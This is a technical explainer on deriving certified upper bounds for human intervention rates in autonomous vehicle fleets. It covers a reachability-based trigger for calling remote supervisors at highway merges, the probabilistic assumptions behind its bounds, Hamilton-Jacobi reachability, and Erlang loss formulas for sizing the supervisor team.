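# Certifying upper bounds on human intervention rates for autonomous vehicles

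## What an intervention rate is and what certifying a limit on it means

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck whose software steers, brakes, accelerates and tracks the road around it. The software handles some situations less well than others, so developers have people help with those. A person may sit in the driver's seat, watch over a video link, or answer questions that the car sends to an office. An intervention occurs when a human takes control of the vehicle or must stand ready to take it. The intervention rate is the number of interventions, or the human time they take, for a given amount of driving.

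The intervention rate determines how many people a fleet has to employ. If every car needs its own remote supervisor for the whole trip, moving the driver from the car to an office saves no labour. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) asked whether one human really has to supervise one machine at all times when a mistake can kill. They use the analogy of air traffic control, where a controller on the ground coordinates many aircraft, and give a rough estimate for a 15-mile highway trip at 50 miles per hour, which lasts 18 minutes. If the car merges once and a remote human needs 60 seconds to take control and finish the merge, that human is busy for 5.55% of the trip, so one person could in theory cover the merges of 18 cars.

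The sum works only if no two of the 18 merges overlap, and nothing on a real road prevents overlap. If the cars merge at unrelated times, two or more need a human at once about 26% of the time, and none needs one about 36% of the time. A roster based on the average therefore fails within minutes, even though the average is correct.

So anyone who wants to use fewer than one human per car has to show an upper limit on the demand for humans, not just an average. Certifying such a limit means deriving it from stated assumptions, with a stated chance of being wrong, so that a sceptic can check each step.

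### Who the human is

*Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, legally defines human roles by where the person sits and what the person may do. A test driver, commonly called a safety driver, sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and can take over immediately. A remote driver sits elsewhere, holds the licence for that type of vehicle, and performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant provides information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, but does not drive.

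The supervisor in Hickert and colleagues' model is a remote human who can watch an autonomous vehicle and take control of it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, would class that person as a remote driver even while they are only watching, because its definition of remote driving includes monitoring the road in order to take immediate, safety-critical action. That seems right for counting purposes, because a person who must be ready to brake for one car cannot also be ready to brake for another. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention, so a slow assistant mostly causes delay, whereas a slow supervisor leaves a car in fast traffic with no backup. Robotaxi companies use both arrangements. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Waymo's remote staff only advise, while Tesla's may take direct control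 at up to 10 miles per hour.

A fleet can have many more cars than humans even if nobody drives more than one car at a time. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) collects the tasks of a control centre from earlier literature and splits them between a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for trouble, and remote operators, who each deal with one vehicle at a time. It separates these roles on the grounds that building up a picture of one vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention to combine with watching a fleet. When remote help fails, a field operator goes to the car. Any figure for humans per fleet therefore depends on which of these people it includes.

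### What the rate counts

California used to require companies to report disengagements, meaning every switch out of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped the count because it gave no meaningful insight into safety. Commenters on the draft had also pressed for the change, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine events. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules adopted in April 2026, which instead require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

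Besides events per mile, researchers measure events per merge, the share of driving time that occupies a human, and vehicles per human. A change can affect some of these measures and not others. On the 15-mile trip, with a human at every merge, the four figures are about 67 events per 1,000 miles, one event per merge, 5.55% of driving time and 18 vehicles per human. Shortening each takeover from 60 seconds to 30 halves the share of time and doubles the vehicles per human to 36, but doesn't change the counts per mile and per merge. Calling a human at only 40% of merges, with takeovers still lasting 60 seconds, improves all four figures, to 27 events per 1,000 miles, 0.4 per merge, 2.2% of driving time and 45 vehicles per human.

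Vehicles per human is the easiest figure to quote and the easiest to misread. Hickert and colleagues scale up their figure of 18 cars to include cars that never merge, because only about a third of US driving takes place on highways with ramps. They give the larger number as 66 in one passage and 52 in another, but dividing 18 by a third gives 54. Waymo has a little over 40 vehicles for each remote agent on duty, based on figures in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, but the two ratios describe staffing for different jobs, since Waymo's agents give advice and do not take over merges.

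### Why staff to a limit

A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what happens when demand for human help rises above its average. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and that the requests came in a spike. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

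A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve for any system that treats each car and each request for help as independent. The 26% figure for 18 merging cars also depends on that independence, so it would be far too low in a blackout.

These were requests for advice, and the consequence Waymo describes was delay. A merging car, however, has no time to wait in a queue, so Hickert and colleagues count every call made while all supervisors are busy as a dangerous situation. Underestimating the demand for supervisors is much worse than overestimating it, because it leaves a car to merge without its backup rather than leaving some supervisors idle.

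Besides a certified limit on the average rate, the operator needs to know how often demand for help will exceed what the team can handle. A fleet that provably needs help for at most 5.55% of its driving time can still need it for four cars in the same minute. Hickert and colleagues express this as a reliability. At 99.9% reliability, one call in 1,000, on average, comes when nobody is free.

### Worst cases, model probabilities and data

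A limit can be based on a worst-case claim, a probability from a traffic model, or a driving record. These can each fail differently, and published results sometimes combine them.

A worst-case claim covers every motion that the model allows. Consider a car travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, that can gain at most 2 metres per second of speed each second. In the next 5 seconds it will travel no more than 175 metres. This holds whether the driver brakes, coasts or floors the pedal, so the claim involves no probability. But it depends on the acceleration limit being correct. If the car can gain 3 metres per second each second, it could travel up to 187.5 metres, and the claim is false. Even the worst case used by Hickert and colleagues therefore depends on a judgment about how hard people accelerate. They take their maximum accelerations from the Intelligent Driver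 Model, a formula that imitates ordinary human driving, and suggest that an operator could derive a practical ceiling from data.

The probability that some highway car can reach the merge point within those 5 seconds depends on where the cars are, so it can't be calculated from physics alone. Consider a car at a random place on a circular road of 1,750 metres, a common stand-in for an endless highway. Its 175 metres of reach cover a tenth of the circle, so the probability that it can reach a given merge point is 0.1. With three such cars, the probability that at least one can reach it is at most 0.3, whether they travel spread out or in a bunch, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. This bound assumes that each car is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. A jam that forms every afternoon just before the ramp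 breaks that assumption, and Hickert and colleagues leave routine congestion around the merge point out of their analysis.

An analyst calculates a confidence bound from a driving record instead. Suppose a car completes 1,000 merges without human intervention. If its true intervention rate were 0.3% or more, a record that clean would occur at most about one time in 20, so the analyst can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. The 95% describes the method, which would give a correct limit in at least 95% of repeated samples. The method doesn't require a traffic model, but the merges must be independent of one another and resemble future merges. A software update can make future merges differ from the recorded ones.

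Reported figures can rest on different kinds of evidence. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* gives the best-known result from Hickert and colleagues: when 30% of the cars on the road are autonomous and adjust their driving to let others in, one supervisor for every 47 autonomous vehicles covers 99.9999% of merging cases. That probability comes from a traffic model that includes a worst-case test, not from road measurements, and MIT News describes remote supervision at high speed as hypothetical. An operator would need about three million consecutive answered calls to establish from records alone, at 95% confidence, that no more than one call in a million goes unanswered.

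### Reachable sets, too large and too small

The 175 metres came from a very simple case of reachability analysis, which means working out the set of all states that a system could enter from where it is now, whatever its controls do within their limits. For a car, a state might be its position and speed. Write $R_t(X_0)$ for the states that the car could be in at time $t$ if it starts somewhere in the set $X_0$. The reachable set over a horizon of $T$ seconds collects the states for every moment up to $T$, in the form given in *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023):

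$$R_{[0,T]}(X_0) = \bigcup_{t \in [0,T]} R_t(X_0)$$

On a single lane with capped acceleration, the farthest point a car can reach is simple enough to calculate by hand. For many other systems, computing the exact set of reachable states is infeasible, so researchers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (2022) calls this larger set an over-approximation. If it contains no unsafe states, the car cannot reach one.

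Overestimating a car's reach causes false alarms. Suppose the merge point lies 200 metres ahead of a highway car whose true reach is 175 metres. If the computed reach is 210 metres, the system calls a human for a conflict that cannot arise within the horizon. On the 1,750-metre circle, the same error raises the probability of a call from 0.10 to 0.12, which adds a fifth more calls, all of them unnecessary.

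Now suppose the merge point is at 170 metres and a program tries only a sample of the possible accelerations. If the hardest acceleration in the sample carries the car 160 metres, no call goes out, although the car can reach the merge point. Hickert and colleagues see this as a weakness of sampling, which may need less computation but is not guaranteed to find the whole set.

Over-approximation gets worse the further ahead one looks. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) reports that the error can become a problem over long horizons, and its method uses any spare computing time to repeat the calculation in smaller time steps. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) describes a similar problem in driving, where the region another road user might occupy grows unrealistically large over long horizons. Looking fewer seconds ahead shrinks the set, but the human needs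 some of those seconds to take over.

Calling a supervisor too often is the safer error when considering a single merge, but with a fixed team of supervisors it can also create risk, because a supervisor busy with a needless call is not free to take a necessary one.

### A low rate is not a safe car

The easiest way to reach an intervention rate of zero, in any unit, is to build a car that never requests human help, even when it is about to merge into another vehicle. A developer can also reduce the number of requests without improving the driving, by raising the level of uncertainty at which the software requests help.

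An intervention rate depends on what triggers an intervention. In Hickert and colleagues' model, a supervisor takes over when both the merging car and a highway vehicle could reach the merge point within the horizon, regardless of the software's estimate of its own ability. Waymo's cars request help when their own software detects a reason to. A safety driver decides in person, and a cautious driver raises the count, which is partly why California's disengagement reports revealed so little about safety.

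An answered call does not guarantee a safe merge either. Hickert and colleagues are explicit that safety in their sense is what capable and attentive human drivers provide, and that such drivers still crash. Nor does an unanswered call have to end in a crash, because the test assumes harder acceleration than most drivers will use. If $P_k$ is the share of calls that find all $k$ supervisors busy, the crash rate per call is

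$$P_k \, q_u + (1 - P_k)\, q_s,$$

where $q_u$ is the chance of a crash in an unsupervised merge and $q_s$ the chance in a supervised one. The queueing analysis limits $P_k$ and nothing else. At a reliability of 99.9999%, unsupervised merges add at most one crash per million calls, even if every one of them ends badly. If supervisors crash in one merge out of 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, their own errors cause ten times as many.

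## Deciding when a merging car needs a human

A supervisor adds little when a car merges onto an empty highway, because there is no traffic to hit. Hickert and colleagues therefore call a supervisor only when a merging car and a highway vehicle could both reach the merge point in the next few seconds. They first posted the method in 2021, and MIT News dates the journal version to April 2023.

The rule is useful only if it catches the dangerous merges and makes few enough calls for a small team to handle. We can show that it catches them using only simple physics and a cap on how hard people accelerate. To show that calls are rare, we need a model of where highway cars are, and the resulting upper bound on the call rate stops being informative in fairly light traffic.

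### The trigger

The trigger checks the merging car and each highway vehicle separately, and assumes that each accelerates as hard as it can for the whole horizon. For a vehicle with speed $v$ and maximum acceleration $a$, the reachable distance over a horizon of $T$ seconds is

$$d = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2.$$

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers at its current speed, and the second is the extra distance it gains by accelerating throughout. The vehicle satisfies its half of the trigger condition if $d$ is at least its distance to the merge point.

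With a horizon of 5 seconds and an illustrative maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared (m/s²), a highway car at 30 metres per second can travel up to 150 + 18.75 = 168.75 metres. A merging car at 20 metres per second can travel up to 100 + 18.75 = 118.75 metres. With an 8-second horizon, these distances grow to 288 and 208 metres.

| Highway car's distance to merge point | Merging car's distance to merge point | 5-second horizon | 8-second horizon |
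|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 100 m | call | call |
| 200 m | 100 m | no call | call |
| 60 m | 130 m | no call | call |
| 300 m | 100 m | no call | no call |

In the third row, the highway car is very close, but the merging car is too far up the ramp to get in its way within 5 seconds. Hickert and colleagues use horizons of 5 to 8 seconds, based on one study of drivers taking over from automation. These horizons may or may not be long enough for a remote human.

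They write the rule formally by looking for the shortest horizon at which both vehicles could be at the merge point:

$$T_{sup} = \min\{\,T \ge 0 : d_{hw}(T) \ge D_{hw} \ \text{and}\ d_{AV}(T) \ge D_{AV}\,\}$$

Here $D_{hw}$ and $D_{AV}$ are the distances of the highway vehicle and the merging car from the merge point. In the second row of the table, the highway car needs 5.8 seconds at full acceleration and the merging car needs 4.3, so $T_{sup}$ is 5.8 seconds. A supervisor who needs 5 seconds to take over can wait another 0.8 seconds, but one who needs 8 seconds is already too late.

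The calculation takes the same few multiplications and additions per vehicle whatever the horizon, so it runs in constant time, or O(1). It doesn't have to step forward through time and track a growing set of possible states, as many reachability methods do, because the hardest acceleration always gives the farthest point and a car passes through every point on the way there. The places it could occupy at some moment within the horizon are therefore exactly the stretch of road from 0 to $d$.

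In a follow-up, *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) apply the same formula to simulated California traffic. They call the resulting stretch an over-approximation, whereas the original paper calls it exact. Both are right, because the stretch is exact only for an idealised car with no top speed. A real car runs short of power as it speeds up, so it covers less ground than the formula allows.

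The rule is also cautious because it never checks whether the two vehicles could be at the merge point at the same time. Suppose a highway car travelling at 30 metres per second is 10 metres short of the merge point, too close to stop before reaching it. The rule still calls a human for a merging car 110 metres away, even though the highway car will pass in about a third of a second and the merging car needs at least 4.7 seconds to get there.

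When the trigger does not call a human, the software still has to drive properly. In the 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues compare such a merge to driving straight along an open lane, and they assume the software has basic skills such as staying in lane. The trigger does not prevent the car from drifting off the ramp or hitting a vehicle stopped beyond the merge point.

### How often a highway vehicle is within reach

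The number of calls depends on the conflict probability, $P(C_{in})$, the probability that at least one highway vehicle could reach the merge point within the horizon. To bound this probability, Hickert and colleagues replace the highway with a single-lane ring road of length $c$ that carries $R$ vehicles.

Let $H_i$ be the distance that vehicle $i$ has to travel, in the direction of traffic, to the merge point. The main assumption is that each vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, so $H_i$ is uniform between 0 and $c$. Vehicle $i$ is within reach when $H_i \le d_i$, which has probability $d_i/c$. A conflict requires at least one such vehicle, so

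$$P(C_{in}) = P\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{R}\{H_i \le d_i\}\right) \le \sum_{i=1}^{R} P(H_i \le d_i) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{R} d_i}{c}.$$

The inequality in the middle is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. For two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so the sum alone is never less than the true value. Repeating this step for each additional vehicle gives the full sum.

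The proof never multiplies probabilities, so it doesn't need the cars' positions to be independent. This is a strength because highway drivers react to one another, keeping gaps and bunching up behind trucks. For example, if five cars travel at 30 metres per second on a ring of 1,687.5 metres, and the reachable distance is 168.75 metres, a tenth of the ring, the limit is 0.5. If the cars keep equal gaps, their reachable stretches never overlap and the true probability is also 0.5. If their positions are independent, it is 0.41. If they travel in a group with 30 metres between one front bumper and the next, it is 0.17. The limit holds in all three cases, but assuming independence would give 0.41, which is too low for the evenly spaced cars.

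The limit stops being useful once there are enough cars. In some of their numerical examples, Hickert and colleagues put 16 cars on a ring where each can reach a tenth of the way round. The sum is then 1.6, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. If the cars' positions are independent, the probability that at least one can reach the merge point is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 0.81. But if the cars are evenly spaced on the 1,687.5-metre ring, they are only 105 metres apart and each can reach 169 metres, so at least one can always reach the merge point and the probability is 1. No proof can bring the limit below 1 here without an extra assumption about how the cars are spaced.

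If every car has the same reachable distance, the limit equals that distance divided by the average spacing between cars. It is below 1 only when cars are, on average, farther apart than they can travel within the horizon. At 30 metres per second with a 5-second horizon, the average spacing must exceed 168.75 metres, which means fewer than 640 cars an hour in the lane. With an 8-second horizon, the flow must be below 375 cars an hour. Cars following at two-second intervals produce a flow of 1,800 cars an hour, so the limit is informative only on quiet highways.

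Hickert and colleagues' first simulation shows how loose the limit can be. They started with a ring of about 1,200 metres, 18 simulated human drivers and a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, then varied the length of the ring, the number of cars and the horizon. In every case a highway car was within reach for a noticeably smaller share of the time than the limit allowed, because the reachable stretches overlapped. In favourable cases a supervisor was active less than 20% of the time. This is decent evidence that the trigger saves labour, at least with simulated drivers, but weak evidence for the limit itself. The baseline cars averaged 67 metres apart, and a car at 50 miles per hour covers 112 metres in 5 seconds without accelerating. At that speed and horizon the limit is above 1, so no measurement could have contradicted it.

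### Adding the on-ramp

The conflict probability covers only the highway half of the trigger. Hickert and colleagues also give a limit for both halves together. Let the on-ramp have length $\ell$, at least as long as the merging car's reachable distance $d_q$, and suppose that the merging car is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Then

$$P(\text{both within reach}) \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{R} d_i}{c} \times \frac{d_q}{\ell}.$$

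With three highway cars on the 1,687.5-metre ring, the first factor is 0.3. On a 475-metre ramp, a merging car that can reach 118.75 metres gives a second factor of 0.25. The product is 0.075, a quarter of the limit for the highway alone.

Hickert and colleagues have doubts about this result. When there is traffic on the highway, the merging car often has to yield, and it then spends much of its time just short of the merge point. A stopped car can travel 18.75 metres in 5 seconds, so a car waiting closer than that to the merge point meets the ramp half of the trigger for as long as it waits. If the ramp half holds 60% of the time instead of 25%, the product rises from 0.075 to 0.18.

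Correcting the percentage doesn't fully repair the formula, because the proof multiplies the two probabilities, which is valid only if the ramp and the highway are independent. A car yields because highway vehicles are nearby, so the trigger's two conditions tend to hold at the same time. Without independence, the joint probability is only guaranteed to be no larger than the smaller of the two. In the example that is 0.3, so including the ramp doesn't improve the bound.

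The staffing calculation takes the rate at which merging cars come within reach of the merge point and multiplies it by the conflict probability for the highway. It does not need the joint limit.

### Drivers who accelerate harder than the model

The largest judgment in the trigger is the value of $a$. Hickert and colleagues take it from the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced this model in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce the kinds of congestion seen on German freeways. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (2010) explains that a simulated car never accelerates harder than $a$. If a value reproduces traffic jams well, it describes how hard drivers usually accelerate, which may be well below what an impatient driver in a fast car can do.

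Suppose the true maximum acceleration is 5 m/s². The highway car at 30 metres per second can then travel 212.5 metres in 5 seconds instead of 168.75. A car 200 metres away does not set off the trigger, even though it could arrive in 4.8 seconds.

That example is extreme. The car would arrive at about 120 miles per hour, and a two-tonne car accelerating at 5 m/s² at 50 metres per second needs about 500 kilowatts, before counting air resistance. If the system repeats the check continuously, it also still calls the supervisor, but late. The speeding car comes within the calculated reach after about 0.55 seconds, and the supervisor then has 4.2 seconds before it could arrive at the merge point. The wrong cap therefore takes about 0.8 seconds off the promised 5 seconds. Whether that matters depends on how much spare time the horizon included.

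In the 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues argue that vehicles rarely use their maximum acceleration, so a 5-second horizon gives a supervisor considerably more than 5 seconds in practice. But the gain is modest at highway speeds. With acceleration capped at 1.5 m/s², a highway car that has just come within reach and holds its speed arrives after 5.6 seconds, and the merging car after 5.9.

An operator could instead set the cap from driving data, and *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes how. For each driving situation, it assigns "reasonably foreseeable" maximum values to other road users' speed and acceleration along and across the lane. The guarantee then covers every driver who stays within those values, and someone has to decide how rare a manoeuvre must be to count as unforeseeable.

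A higher cap also means more calls. Raising it from 1.5 to 5 m/s² lengthens the highway car's reach by 26%, which raises the limit for three cars on the ring from 0.30 to 0.38. Lengthening the horizon has a similar effect. An 8-second horizon with the 1.5 m/s² cap reaches 288 metres, far enough to include any car that could arrive within 5 seconds while accelerating at up to 11 m/s². An operator who doubts the cap can therefore use a longer horizon for protection, provided there are enough supervisors to answer the extra calls.

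### From one instant to a whole merge

The conflict probability describes a single instant, but a merge lasts several seconds and highway traffic keeps moving. Repeating the check during the merge makes the trigger safer, but it undermines the limit on the number of calls.

A highway car 250 metres from the merge point is outside the 168.75-metre reach. If it travels at a steady 30 metres per second, three seconds later it is 160 metres away and within that reach. If the merging car is still on the ramp then, the system calls a supervisor for a merge that looked clear at first.

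A merging car at 20 metres per second comes within reach of the merge point when it is 118.75 metres away, and it takes about 6 seconds to get there. Each highway car moves forward 180 metres in that time, so any that started within 168.75 + 180 = 348.75 metres will have been within reach at some point during the approach. With three such cars on the 1,687.5-metre ring, the limit is 0.30 for one instant and 0.62 for the whole merge.

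That calculation assumes that the highway cars hold their speed. A worst-case version uses the original formula with a longer horizon. Let $W$ be the longest time that the approach can take. A highway car that comes within reach at some moment during the approach could, by definition, be at the merge point within $T$ seconds of that moment. It could therefore have been there within $T + W$ seconds of the start, which gives

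$$P(\text{call during the merge}) \le \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left[v_i(T+W) + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i(T+W)^2\right].$$

For $T = 5$ and $W = 6$, each highway car's reach is 420.75 metres and the limit for three cars is 0.75. The limit now falls below 1 only if the lane carries fewer than about 257 cars an hour. If the merging car yields and waits at the end of the ramp, $W$ has no obvious maximum. After half a minute of waiting, the limit is well above 1 for these three cars, and on an ordinary highway a call is close to certain.

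The single-instant limit is appropriate for estimating the share of time that a highway vehicle is within reach, which is what the ring simulation measured. The staffing formula multiplies the number of merging cars by a probability, so that probability should be the share of merges that produce a call at any point. Hickert and colleagues use the conflict probability there without adjusting for the length of the merge. They also have the supervisor stay for the entire merge once called, so a call three seconds into the approach is still a full task. In the three-car example, a manager who used 0.30 instead of 0.62 would plan for about half the calls that could arrive.

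Hickert and colleagues set the conflict probability at 40% in several of their staffing plots. With the speeds and horizon used here, the single-instant limit guarantees that figure only if highway cars average at least 422 metres apart, and the worst-case limit per merge guarantees it only if they average more than a kilometre apart. The true probability might still be near 40% in denser traffic if cars bunch together, but the proof doesn't show this.

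In the 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues check for conflicts every second and record at most one task for each merging car at each merge point. If the need for a supervisor comes and goes, they assign one from the first moment of need to the last. This removes the single-instant problem, but the count comes from a simulation instead of a proof, so it depends on the simulated traffic.

### Other lanes, jams and sensors

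Hickert and colleagues' ring has one lane, but they argue that the reachable distance remains a valid maximum when cars change lanes. A car that changes lanes spends some of its motion going sideways, so it cannot get farther along the road than a car that drives straight at full acceleration.

This determines how far a car can go, but not which cars to include. The 2024 version checks only vehicles in the lane that the merging car is entering. A car 50 metres back in the next lane over could move across during the merge, and the check would miss it until it changed lanes. Checking every lane from which a car could move across fixes this, but if two lanes carry equal traffic, the sum in the union bound doubles, and a limit of 0.6 becomes 1.2.

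The assumption that cars are equally likely to be anywhere on the ring raises a harder problem. Hickert and colleagues point out that it holds in free-flowing traffic, and also in stop-and-go traffic if jams are as likely in one place as another. They leave out routine congestion at the merge point because they are interested in high-speed merges. The assumption is natural on a plain ring, where every point is alike, but an on-ramp makes the merge point different, and the proof is about what happens there.

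The traffic research behind the driver model gives reason to doubt the assumption that highway cars are spread uniformly along the road. Treiber and colleagues present German freeway data in which jams form at particular spots, such as intersections, closed lanes and uphill stretches, and some jams stay there. In their model, a local drop in road capacity has practically the same effect as an on-ramp. If highway cars are twice as likely to be in the stretch before the merge point as the uniform assumption allows, the limit has to double too.

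Slower traffic shortens each car's reach, but usually not by enough to offset the closer spacing between cars. At 5 metres per second, a car can still reach 43.75 metres in 5 seconds. In a queue with cars 20 metres apart, at least two are always within reach, so every merge produces a call once the merging car gets close. The most cars merge during rush hour, so an operator that plans for the free-flow limit will have its largest shortage of supervisors then.

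The trigger also requires the positions and speeds of the highway vehicles. A simulation already contains this information. On a real ramp, sensors would have to detect a car 169 metres up the highway for a 5-second horizon and 288 metres for an 8-second one, sometimes around a bend or past a barrier. Hickert and colleagues treat the positions and speeds as known.

Adding a margin to the reachable distance accounts for small measurement errors. If the measured distance can be wrong by 2 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, a margin of 2 + (1 × 5) = 7 metres restores the guarantee for a 5-second horizon. A margin doesn't help if the sensors fail to detect a vehicle, because the system then doesn't call a supervisor. A reliability of 99.9999% means that about one call in a million finds every supervisor busy, and it excludes merges where the system made no call. If sensors miss one conflict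 in 10,000, missed conflicts outnumber unanswered calls by about a hundred to one.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The trigger's formula is quick to compute because it treats each vehicle as a point on a line. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a more general method that handles steering, acceleration that weakens with speed, and bounded disturbances such as wind. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a game between two players. One controls the vehicle and tries to keep it out of a set of unsafe states, while the other controls everything that could go wrong and tries to push it in. The analyst computes all the starting states from which the second player can force the vehicle into the unsafe set, whatever the first player does.

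To do this, the analyst defines a function $g(x)$ that is zero or negative exactly when the state $x$ is unsafe, and then solves backwards in time for a function $G(t,x)$:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\min_{b}\ \nabla G \cdot f(x,a,b) = 0, \qquad G(0,x) = g(x)$$

Here $a$ is the first player's control, $b$ is the second player's, and $f$ describes how the state changes. The second player can force the vehicle into an unsafe state at the end of the horizon exactly when the vehicle starts in a state where $G$ is zero or negative. A safety check must cover unsafe states at any moment within the horizon, and a similar equation handles that case.

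The usual way to solve the equation is on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With one highway car, the merging problem has four variables, a position and a speed for each vehicle. At 100 grid values per variable, that makes 100 million grid points. A second highway car adds two variables and raises the total to a trillion. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Under Hickert and colleagues' rule, a second highway car requires one more evaluation of $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$.

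Researchers have found ways to avoid the heavy computation for some problems. Chen and Tomlin find exact solutions for systems whose dynamics separate into parts that do not affect one another. Hickert and colleagues rely on a similar separation to check the merging car and the highway car one at a time. Bansal and colleagues describe a proof that combines solutions for pairs of vehicles to establish collision avoidance among three. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, which uses a neural network instead of a grid. Bansal and colleagues had left open what guarantees such learned approximations could support.

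Hickert and colleagues suggest Hamilton-Jacobi methods for future work on more complicated scenarios. For merging, the standard version would call supervisors less often, because it treats a state as safe whenever some manoeuvre by the merging car avoids the collision. That works only if the car carries out the manoeuvre, and supervisors are there because nobody yet trusts the software to do so. Hickert and colleagues instead assume only that the merging car and the highway drivers stay within their acceleration limits.

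## How many supervisors a fleet needs

The trigger only helps if a supervisor is free when it fires. Hickert and colleagues calculate how often no supervisor will be free, using a formula that telephone engineers developed to decide how many lines an exchange needed. Supervisors take the place of phone lines, so a car that needs to merge while all of them are busy merges unsupervised, just as a caller could not get through when every line was busy.

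### One stream of calls

Theorem 1 of their paper starts with $n$ on-ramps. Autonomous cars come within reach of the merge point on ramp $j$ at an average rate of $\lambda_j$ per hour. These arrivals form a Poisson process, which means that the chance of a car arriving in the next second is always the same, no matter how recently the last one came. Traffic engineers commonly model on-ramps this way.

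Two properties of Poisson processes turn the whole network into a single stream. If independent Poisson processes run side by side, their combined arrivals form another one, and the rates add up. If each arrival then counts with some fixed probability, independently of the others, the arrivals that count are still a Poisson process, at a proportionally lower rate. A merging car that has come within reach needs a human only if a highway vehicle is also within reach, which has probability $P(C_{in})$, so calls reach the control centre at the rate

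$$\lambda = (\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)\,P(C_{in}).$$

The number of ramps matters only because it affects total traffic. Ten ramps with 1,000 cars an hour each produce the same $\lambda$ as a hundred ramps with 100 each.

There are $k$ supervisors on duty, and each handles one merge at a time. A supervisor who worked without a break would finish $\mu$ merges an hour, so a merge takes $1/\mu$ hours on average. A call that arrives when all $k$ are busy does not wait, because the danger is immediate.

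### The loss formula

The offered load is $a = \lambda/\mu$, the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them. The fraction of calls that go unsupervised is

$$P_k = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} a^i/i!},$$

where $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$, and $0!$ is 1. This is the Erlang loss formula, or Erlang B.

The formula for $P_k$ comes from a balancing argument. New calls raise the number of busy supervisors from $i-1$ to $i$ at rate $\lambda$, and finished tasks lower it again at rate $i\mu$. Over a long period these two changes happen equally often, so the team spends $a/i$ times as long with $i$ supervisors busy as with $i-1$. Applying this repeatedly shows that the time with $i$ busy is proportional to $a^i/i!$. Dividing by the sum of these terms gives the share of time with each number busy, and $P_k$ is the share with all $k$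 busy. It is also the share of calls that arrive when all $k$ are busy, because Poisson calls arrive at the same rate however many supervisors are busy.

The operator doesn't know $P(C_{in})$ exactly and has only an upper limit on it. That is enough, as we can see by turning the formula upside down:

$$\frac{1}{P_k} = 1 + \frac{k}{a} + \frac{k(k-1)}{a^2} + \dots + \frac{k!}{a^k}.$$

Every term after the first shrinks as the offered load $a$ grows, so $P_k$ rises. An upper limit on $P(C_{in})$ gives an upper limit on the load, which gives an upper limit on the unsupervised fraction. But the limit on $P(C_{in})$ has to hold for the whole merge, not just for one instant.

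### A team for 3,000 merges an hour

Suppose 10,000 vehicles an hour enter a highway network from its ramps, 30% of them are autonomous, the conflict probability is 0.4 and the average task takes 30 seconds. Hickert and colleagues include these values in their plots. Each hour, 3,000 autonomous cars merge and 1,200 of them need a human. That creates 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, of work every hour, so the offered load is 10.

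Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, use the same formula to staff remote help for driverless cars, and they give a recursion that avoids the factorials:

$$P_k = \frac{a\,P_{k-1}}{k + a\,P_{k-1}}, \qquad P_0 = 1.$$

With one supervisor, 10/11, or 91%, of calls go unsupervised. With two, the share is 9.09/11.09, or 82%. Repeating the calculation for more supervisors gives the following results.

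| Supervisors on duty | Unsupervised fraction | Average time between unsupervised merges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 14 seconds |
| 18 | 0.71% | 7 minutes |
| 21 | 0.089% | 56 minutes |
| 24 | 0.0073% | 11 hours |
| 27 | 0.00042% | 8 days |
| 29 | 0.00005% | 68 days |

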